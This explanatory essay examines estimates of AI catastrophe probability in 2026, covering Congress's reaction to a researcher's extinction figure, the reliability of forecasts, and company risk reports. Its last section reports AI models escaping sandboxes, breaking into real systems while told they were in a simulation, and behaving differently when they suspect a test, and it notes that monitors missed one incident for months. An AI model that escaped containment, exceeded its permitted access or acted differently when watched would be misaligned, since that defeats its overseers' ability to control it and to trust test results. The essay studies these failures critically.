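Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September, PBS News reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It was unlikely to pass soon, because Republicans controlled both chambers and the House had been due to leave the week before on a six-week recess until the midterm elections. Several Democrats were already talking about AI as a task for 2027, if they won a majority.

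### What lawmakers and reporters repeated

Solender, Reuters and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) together reported the reactions of about a dozen members of Congress. None of the quoted remarks included Hubinger's figure. Others among the dozens who spoke up may have cited it, but most evidently did not. Democratic senator Mark Kelly said Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan said it was past time for Congress to do its job.

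Sanders was trying to persuade colleagues to attend a briefing on the dangers of AI, so he had a reason to use the figure. But the parts of his letter that Curi quotes mention Coxon's post without giving a probability. The bill does not depend on one either. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A senator could vote for the bill while believing that the chance of extinction was 1%, or without having any estimate.

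Leaving out Hubinger's figure also meant leaving out its caveats, that it was a personal view and did not apply to existing models. But the lawmakers did not present his guess as a measurement, although critics of false precision would have expected them to. Of the politicians, Darren Jones came closest to using it, in his letter about a treaty.

Journalists used Hubinger's number more and changed it more. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "over 10%" to "10%", which turned a minimum into a best estimate and made it more exact than what he had said. The article did mention that he thought current risks were low. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, wrote that "Anthropic researchers" had put the odds in double digits, when only one of them had. In his explainer the same day,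 Scribner wrote that the researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which is much vaguer than Hubinger's estimate and would also cover one in a billion.

The deadlines were also easy to mix up. Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", a little over four years away, while Hubinger wrote of "the next decade", which runs to 2036. Applying the 10% to Coxon's deadline would more than double the implied risk per year. An honest reader could make this mistake because Hubinger opened his reply by saying that Coxon was correct.

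### What the number added

The bill is the easiest part to check, because Sanders and Casar described it before and after Hubinger's post. Their 3 September announcement already included the permanent ban, the pause and a new Cabinet-level agency. The ban and the agency were still the main measures when *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported the launch on 23 September. Hubinger's figure may have drawn some attention to the bill, but it can't be why Sanders and Casar proposed it.

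Congress was already considering several other AI safety bills before the post, according to Scribner, including one introduced in response to rogue agents. Two days after the resignation, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce another as early as the following week. Senators rarely draft and negotiate a bill in two days, so that work had probably begun before the resignation. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributed Congress's interest in AI to autonomous cyberattacks, which fits what Sanders and Casar wrote at the time.

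In April, Sanders's panel, livestreamed from the Capitol, heard Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, which was at least as high as Hubinger's minimum. There was no uproar in Congress. By September, AI agents had attacked a real company, a researcher had resigned in public, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just called for AI companies to slow down. Any of these might explain the different reaction, but Hubinger's number can't, because it was hardly new. The comparison with April is rough, because Hinton is a retired scientist, while Hubinger was leading a team at one of the companies he was warning about.

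Hubinger's post may have mattered because it made Coxon harder to dismiss. A company can often dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled or mistaken, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. But Hubinger had already endorsed Coxon in the sentence before the 10% probability, where he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Solender quoted that sentence and left out the 10%, and his article still described Congress as in a panic.

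Coxon's own post is further evidence of this. It contained no percentage, yet it had over 115 million views by the following day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Its vivid deadline may have helped draw attention, as a probability does in other warnings.

The figure probably mattered more to the press than to Congress. It gave editors a headline and explainers such as Scribner's a reason to list other people's estimates. Some lawmakers must have read those stories, and they could have acted on the figure without quoting it. That indirect effect could be large, but nobody has measured it.

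Stirling's political objection is that officials use numbers to close down argument. If Hubinger's figure had done this, the proposals in Congress should have converged. Instead they ranged from a total ban to a new committee, and one senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This is evidence against Stirling, at least for the first few days, but it is mild because lawmakers hardly used the number. We can't tell from this episode what happens when an official bases a policy on one.

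### Lina Khan's optimistic 15%

In late 2023 the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose asked Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, for her p(doom). She said she was an optimist and put it at about 15%.

In the AI world, that was a reasonable way to describe it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has given 70–80%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to study the problem, has given more than 95%. Khan's 15% is optimistic by comparison. But a newcomer would compare it with other risks of dying, and by that standard it is dreadful. It is only slightly lower than the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-shot revolver.

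Khan's 15% is also above Hubinger's minimum of 10%, though she gave no deadline, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. In public, she offered her figure as reassurance, while Hubinger offered "over 10%" as a warning. The tone differed because Khan was placing herself among people who expected worse and Hubinger was confirming a colleague's alarm.

Khan's answer weakens the case that a number is clearer than words. Roose's readers learned more from it than they would have from "I'm an optimist" alone, because nobody would have guessed 15% from that. But they still had to decide whether 15% was high or low, and her calling herself an optimist pushed them towards low. LeCun's comparison with nuclear war shows how worried he is relative to another danger, but readers need their own estimate of the chance of nuclear war to turn it into a number.

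### Advertisement or warning?

Many critics think AI companies warn of catastrophe because it is good for business. They argue that saying a product might end the world makes it seem powerful, which attracts investors and customers, and makes the company seem responsible enough to be trusted with it. They add that talking about extinction helps companies avoid discussing the harms they are causing now. In 2023 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on an influential critique of language models argued that talk of hypothetical dangers drew attention away from exploited workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

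The September timing made the suspicion somewhat more plausible. Nolan reports that Anthropic hoped to go public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own offering at more than $1 trillion.

Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt, and his behaviour supports the denial. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if fear of AI made investors keener on the whole industry, but he would lose money if lawmakers adopted the pause he suggested. On balance, he gave up money to give his warning, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than anyone else in the episode offered.

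But Coxon gave no probability. Hubinger gave one and kept his job, and the chief executives in the table run companies that need to raise enormous sums. Coxon's sacrifice is strong evidence that he believes what he wrote, but it is weaker evidence that Hubinger believes his own estimate and hardly any evidence that Musk or Amodei believe theirs.

There are other reasons to doubt that advertising explains the figures. A company can show off its models without frightening people. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Alarm can also lead governments to restrict a company's products. In June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and it let one return in a limited form only after Anthropic added safeguards. And Legg gave his estimate in 2011, when there was no AI chatbot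 to sell.

Amodei's 25% estimate could help him raise money even if it is honest and he would much prefer the true figure to be zero. Coxon says that Anthropic's staff understand the danger and race ahead anyway, because they think no rival would be as careful. On that reasoning, a higher risk makes it more important that Anthropic develops the technology first, and makes the next round of spending easier to justify. Coxon also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China among people who use such fears to justify pushing ahead.

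The charge of distraction is harder to test, because nobody knows what Congress would have discussed otherwise. In this episode, present and catastrophic harms were less separate than the critics suggest. The main evidence in Sanders's announcement was break-ins by AI agents, which were a present harm. At the April panel, Tegmark talked about both extinction and a mother whose son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The complaint looks stronger for harms that resemble a rogue AI less, such as low pay for workers who label training data, which hardly came up in the September coverage.

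Azeem Azhar, an AI investor and researcher, wrote that if Anthropic really believed in the danger, it should appear in the prospectus, the document in which a company tells investors about its risks before selling them shares. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a company conceals, so being wrong in a prospectus carries more legal risk than being wrong in a social media post. But lawyers have good reason to list even remote dangers, whether or not anyone at the company worries about them. Mentioning extinction in the prospectus would therefore prove little about what Anthropic's leaders believe, but omitting it would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's 25% estimate.

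## Can anyone check whether a probability of AI catastrophe is right?

Even a sincere estimate can be wrong. In September 2026 Scribner told Axios readers that there was no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. The fullest case for that view is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The two Princeton computer scientists looked for anything that could justify the extinction estimates then used in policy debates, and found nothing. They object to governments using such forecasts, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason, and a percentage alone isn't enough. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results.

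### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by counting past cases, reasoning from a theory, or pointing to a record of good judgement.

Estimating a probability by counting past cases requires a reference class, a set of similar cases. No reference class is perfect, even for car crashes, and AI may differ only in degree. But the classes proposed for AI are much more remote. They include extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, and none of them shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected such classes anyway, while granting that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". Readers of an estimate built this way can at least see which comparison it rests on and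 argue for another.

Even plentiful data doesn't always help. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the frequency of attacks fell very regularly as the death toll rose. Extending that pattern to all of humanity gives a chance of about three in a billion that terrorists kill everyone in the next 50 years. But the data span three powers of ten in death toll, and the extension covers another seven. If the trend curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller. AI has killed far fewer people than terrorists have, so forecasters of AI catastrophe have even less data to extend.

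Theory can fill the gap when the system is purely physical. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin farming. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to calculate how much computing a machine would need to match a human brain. Even a correct answer would only help predict when such a machine might arrive, not whether people could control it.

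That leaves judgement, which people can trust if the forecaster has often been right about similar questions. A superb record on elections, for example, is little reason to trust someone's probability of AI catastrophe.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to find out how much careful judges would agree. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which even Narayanan and Kapoor call the best exercise of its kind, brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on questions about the next year or two.

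Participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and spent four months trying to change one another's minds. The organisers could not reward correct predictions of extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the money, so they paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say. The table gives participants' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

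| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the AI experts gave a probability of 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave less than 0.12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts over four months of argument, despite financial incentives.

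The experts may not have been typical. Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement treats extinction as one of the world's most important problems. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed for months of work on extinction risk may have been unusually open to the idea that extinction could happen.

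The wording of the question may matter even more. In a survey that titotal discusses, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to give the chance as "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. At least one of those answers must be far off. An employee of the institute argued, plausibly, that experts and superforecasters would be harder to sway because they had already thought about the subject. But even a much smaller effect could move an estimate from 3% to 0.03%.

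The tournament participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-term indicators. If both groups expect much the same over the next few years, what happens in those years can't show which group is right about the end of the century.

### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who forecast AI extinction share a bias towards worry. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work with colleagues who believe the same. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment. The hobby forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism community, so superforecasters may lean towards worry as well. If election forecasters shared a bias, a few elections would reveal it, but extinction forecasters never get that correction.

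Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that the forecasting website Metaculus uses. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score and can never recover. They conclude that forecasters who are unsure will rationally report the high end of their range.

This argument is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting the average, 0.505%, earns the best expected score. That is also the right number for the forecaster to use when buying insurance, even though it looks inflated at about 50 times the lower figure and half the higher one. It misleads only people who take it for the most likely value.

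A mistaken idea of modesty could inflate estimates more. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, feels it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that there won't be one, and says 5%. Geologists' best estimate is about one in 14,000, which is about 700 times lower.

Estimates can also be too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He imagined six hurdles, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and multiplied. But a candidate who clears the first hurdle is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the next should rise. Anyone who breaks an AI disaster into many steps and multiplies their probabilities can make the same error.

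Narayanan and Kapoor know that forecasters may underestimate the risk, but they deliberately leave out the reasons why. They say that people use high estimates to argue for restricting AI, so those people must prove the estimates. If someone used a low estimate to argue for restrictions, it would deserve the same scrutiny.

A reader commenting below their essay objected that unreliability is a problem for both sides of the argument. The essay also claims that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. If nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a policy would increase it.

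The objection is right about that claim, but the burden-of-proof rule could still hold without it. Courts presume innocence without believing that most defendants are innocent. But the rule needs a reason why restrictions on AI companies must be justified, when the companies' work may expose billions of people to a danger they never agreed to. Somebody who thinks that exposure also infringes on freedom would put the burden on the companies. Showing that forecasts are poor doesn't settle which view is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice is easier to accept, because they want policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

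### The estimates in 2026

The newest estimates at least define their events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. Each week, every model searches the web, chooses its sources and gives a probability with a short explanation. The institute also runs a regular panel of human experts, whom it questioned between 19 May and 10 June. The figures below are for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least about a tenth of humanity, and come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

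| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, 10 September | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Human experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Human experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Human experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers are for the loss of a tenth of humanity rather than extinction, so comparing them with the tournament's 3% doesn't show that experts have become more worried. The institute itself was careless about this distinction when it launched AIRO. It presented Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within a few decades, although he had specified neither extinction nor a time frame.

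The AI models' estimates also differ from one another. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The median was 6% on 10 September, but about two weeks later Harford found it below 5%. New information might justify such a change, but a reader who sees only the dashboard's latest number can't tell how much it might change by next month.

The expert panel's last two rows are more informative. Expected risk by 2050 is five times higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly, and by 2030 we will know roughly which happened. That would settle part of the disagreement, but not whether 5% is the right figure if progress is rapid.

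A survey by MIT and the University of Queensland produced figures that look far more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts reconsidered their answers after seeing the group's. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm "that could kill millions".

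Most of the gap between this figure and the other panel's 0.3% by 2030 may come from the definition of catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explained that an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A purely financial disaster would qualify. The MIT study also reported averages, which a few experts with very high estimates can raise. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10% and the median is 1%.

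### How many questions would expose a bad forecaster?

None of these surveys shows whose judgement to trust. A track record might, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no feasible record could reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

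F is the better forecaster by construction. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. For example, forecasters F and G might give probabilities of 0.5% and 1% to an event whose true probability is 0.5%.

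- The event does not happen: F scores −0.005 and G scores −0.010, so F gains 0.005.
- The event happens: F scores −5.3 and G scores −4.6, so F loses 0.7.

F scores slightly better on nearly every such question and much worse on about one in 200. F's average score is still better, but by only about 0.0015 per question.

Luck can easily hide such a small lead. Narayanan and Kapoor's set-up adds a great deal of luck because F and G forecast different events, and one may get easier questions. If both answer the same questions, they tie exactly on the 99% of questions where the true probability is 1% or more, so the luck on those questions cancels out.

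The number of questions needed then follows in three steps. Call the floor *e*, which here is 0.01, and the true probability *p*.

1. On a question below the floor, F's expected lead is roughly *p* ln(*p*/*e*) − *p* + *e*. Averaged over every *p* from 0 to *e*, this comes to *e*/4. Only a share *e* of all questions fall below the floor, so F's average lead over all of them is *e*²/4, or 0.000025 per question.
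2. The variance of the lead, which measures how much luck moves it, is also about *e*²/4 per question. Nearly all of it comes from the rare occasions when an unlikely event happens.
3. After *N* questions, F's total lead averages *Ne*²/4, with a standard deviation of *e*√*N*/2. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the average lead must be *z* = 1.645 standard deviations. Setting *Ne*²/4 equal to *ze*√*N*/2 gives *N* = 4*z*²/*e*², or about 108,000.

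A judge needs even fewer questions if they are all about rare events. If the true probabilities are spread evenly below 1%, the average lead and its variance are both about *e*/4 per question, and *N* falls to 4*z*²/*e*. The same reasoning applies to the Brier score.

| What F and G forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, probabilities from 0 to 1 | 8*z*²/*e*⁴, about 2.2 billion | 0.7*z*²/*e*⁶, about 1.9 trillion |
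| The same events, probabilities from 0 to 1 | 4*z*²/*e*², about 108,000 | 3*z*²/*e*², about 81,000 |
| The same events, all below 1% | 4*z*²/*e*, about 1,080 | 3*z*²/*e*, about 810 |

The first row is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's figures because they left out constant factors. The last row is rough because only about five of 1,080 such events would happen, too few for the bell curve behind *z* to fit well. Calculating directly from the possible numbers of events gives F a 93% chance of being ahead after 1,080 questions under the logarithmic score, and reaching 95% takes nearly 1,400 questions.

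Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". A long but feasible test could detect it, especially now that AI models can answer thousands of questions. The largest exaggerations are the easiest to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If the 1% estimates were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%.

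The test gets harder as the probabilities shrink. With a floor of one in 10,000, even the best design needs about 108,000 questions. Real forecasters also make other mistakes, which could hide the one the judge is looking for. Real events are often connected too, so a thousand questions about cyberattacks in the same year provide less evidence than a thousand independent questions would.

The test's main limitation is that it covers only small disasters that happen often enough to count. AIRO asks about some of these, and Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones. But extinction depends on whether an AI could defeat every attempt to stop it. None of the smaller questions depends on this, so someone could forecast software failures and cyberattacks perfectly and still have no idea of the answer.

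### What track records show so far

Forecasters think their records are worth more than this. Molly Hickman, who helped to write up the tournament and later joined Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2024 that people can be judged on shorter-term questions about AI. She argued that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss AI as hype. She also values seeing how estimates change. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They had raised it to 70% by 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February.

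Her example of how this could work for AI contains a contradiction she may not have intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack blacked out the United States for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. Since 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, the sceptic's current estimate should be at least ten times higher. Anyone can find this contradiction without waiting for a catastrophe, but only because the sceptic gave numbers instead of saying "negligible". Correcting it would make the sceptic's estimates consistent, though they could still be wrong.

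Hickman's main test now has some results. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised trusting superforecasters over AI experts if forced to choose. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

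The pattern has continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical puzzles, that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), and it solved one in September.

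This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' 0.38%, which may have been low partly because they expected slow progress. In the tournament, they more than quadrupled their extinction estimate when asked to assume that advanced AI would arrive by 2070. But four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, still half the experts' figure, so the two groups also disagreed about what advanced AI would do.

Forecasters' track records don't yet show whose estimates of long-term risk are right. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, on subjects from AI to renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these 38, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about long-term risk. Thirty-eight questions is a small sample, and the next batch of answers is due in 2030.

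A good record may not even carry over to other questions about AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked a well-known set of predictions Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021 and found that the technical ones mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Whether AI kills everyone depends on politics as well as technology, because governments may step in.

### Can AI forecasters do better?

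On ordinary questions, AI models have caught up with people quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest that summer. That gap could easily have been chance, and a year earlier it had been about 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI forecasters held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August.

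These results are a good reason to take AI models as seriously as human forecasters on questions that are resolved within months, but they don't show that either group can reliably forecast extinction. If the best humans have no demonstrated skill at that, matching them is little evidence that the models have it. The models' estimates of AI risk may also derive from the same people whose estimates are in dispute. Alexander describes the open problem as finding out how the models' success fades as questions become less familiar.

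There is already evidence that forecasting skill can fade badly at longer range. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had up to 30 AI models forecast things that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop, such as epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation. Each model gave a range of possible values with probabilities attached. On American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, the more capable models forecast better than the less capable ones two weeks ahead, but worse at 16 and 20 weeks. They recognized the growth but gave too much weight to the possibility that it would continue.

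When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, it wrote that hyperinflation might stabilise after a currency reform, but its forecasts still continued the trend. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

The usual yes-or-no scoring would have missed the problem. On the measles data, the models' Brier scores stayed flat while their full forecasts got worse, because yes-or-no scoring depends only on whether a value passes a threshold. A forecast that overshoots the threshold slightly gets the same score as one that overshoots it a millionfold. Most benchmarks that compare AI forecasters with people use yes-or-no questions, so an AI that matches people on them could still have this problem.

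AI has been progressing fast, but regulation, a chip shortage or a technical dead end could halt that progress. A model that extends such trends too confidently might overstate the risk for 2050. This is only a possibility, since the study didn't cover AI risk and appeared before GPT-6 Astra, which gave the highest risk estimates of AIRO's four models. Forecasters, by contrast, have recently underestimated AI progress.

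## Do company risk reports and formal risk models stand on firmer ground?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction for accuracy, but AI companies regularly get results from testing their models. Anthropic now uses such results in long reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The reports contain counts, such as how often a model broke out of a closed test environment, and verbal ratings of risk, such as "low", but no overall probability of catastrophe. Researchers who want one build a formal model by splitting the catastrophe into stages, estimating a probability for each and multiplying them.

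### From test results to a rating

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and reported that it escaped less often from its sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used files or login details from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

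The 3.1% comes from counting cases, like an insurer's rate of crashes on real roads, but Anthropic's testers chose the scenarios, so the figure isn't the chance of an escape in ordinary use. The model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hardly estimates how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the 3.1% for the effect of the model suspecting a test.

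Anthropic's biology tests produced numbers, but deciding what they meant for risk took judgement. Specialists used the model on research tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's next threshold for biological risk. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but called such assessments "a function of vibes" and wanted to know how high a number would have changed the decision.

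A numerical threshold still requires judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is roughly twice the pace of progress before AI helped. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. If METR and Anthropic mean the same thing by progress, the best guess is just under the threshold, but the range extends well above it. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected.

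METR had much more internal information for that estimate than for its earlier tests of Mythos 5.2. In the earlier tests, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but it relied mainly on one training task and on what Anthropic told it. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

Other companies also base decisions on scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without safeguards. To test for one, they might ask novices to simulate the steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls such capabilities "critical capability levels" and has testers raise an alert before a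 model reaches one.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. An internal group weighs the evidence and advises the company's leaders. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. The decision was cautious and probably wise, but no test score could have determined it.

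### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic has rated the danger from its models' own misbehaviour several times.

| Date | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Harmful autonomous actions by its released models | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by its models | Very low but not negligible |
| June 2026 | Alignment risk from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
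| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| November 2026 | Misalignment risk with Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic (2026) originally gave the June rating as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, and later corrected the summary to match. Someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

In August, Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's argument led to "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less sure of the argument. Anthropic gave the same reason in its September system card, the document that accompanies a new model. The rating therefore combines the size of the risk with the company's confidence in its own reasoning.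 A reader who sees only "low" can't tell a well-understood small risk from a very small one that Anthropic doubts it has understood. Stirling wants experts to keep this distinction between risk and uncertainty.

Anthropic based its August rating on a formula that multiplies the chance that a kind of misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. But Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) fills in the formula with phrases such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated", which can't be multiplied. Many people would call both 10% and 30% "unlikely", yet the product of the chance and the unstopped share is 1% if both are 10% and 9% if both are 30%.

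Describing the risk in words may still be more honest than using decimals, because Anthropic has no count of hidden misalignment cases from which to calculate a percentage. Critics can also dispute the report's claims one at a time, as Mowshowitz did at length. He accepted several but rejected the claim that Anthropic's list of dangers was complete enough.

Anthropic has claimed that it would probably catch a dangerous model, because the model would have to misbehave many times and monitors would see at least one attempt. The cybersecurity incidents tested this claim. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, told that they were in a simulation, broke into real systems through an internet connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one case from January, which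 staff found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is evidence in the company's favour, but the incidents show that a monitor can miss misbehaviour for months, even when the model isn't trying to hide it.

Tests can also become too easy to show how capable a model is. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, noted that the company was less confident in its "low" rating for automated research because models had reached the top of its best tests.

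Even a well-founded rating may cover a different risk from the one a lawmaker has in mind. Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025). Less than a year later, he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He need not have changed his mind, because the report covered models in use in the summer of 2025 and his estimate covers models that nobody has built yet.

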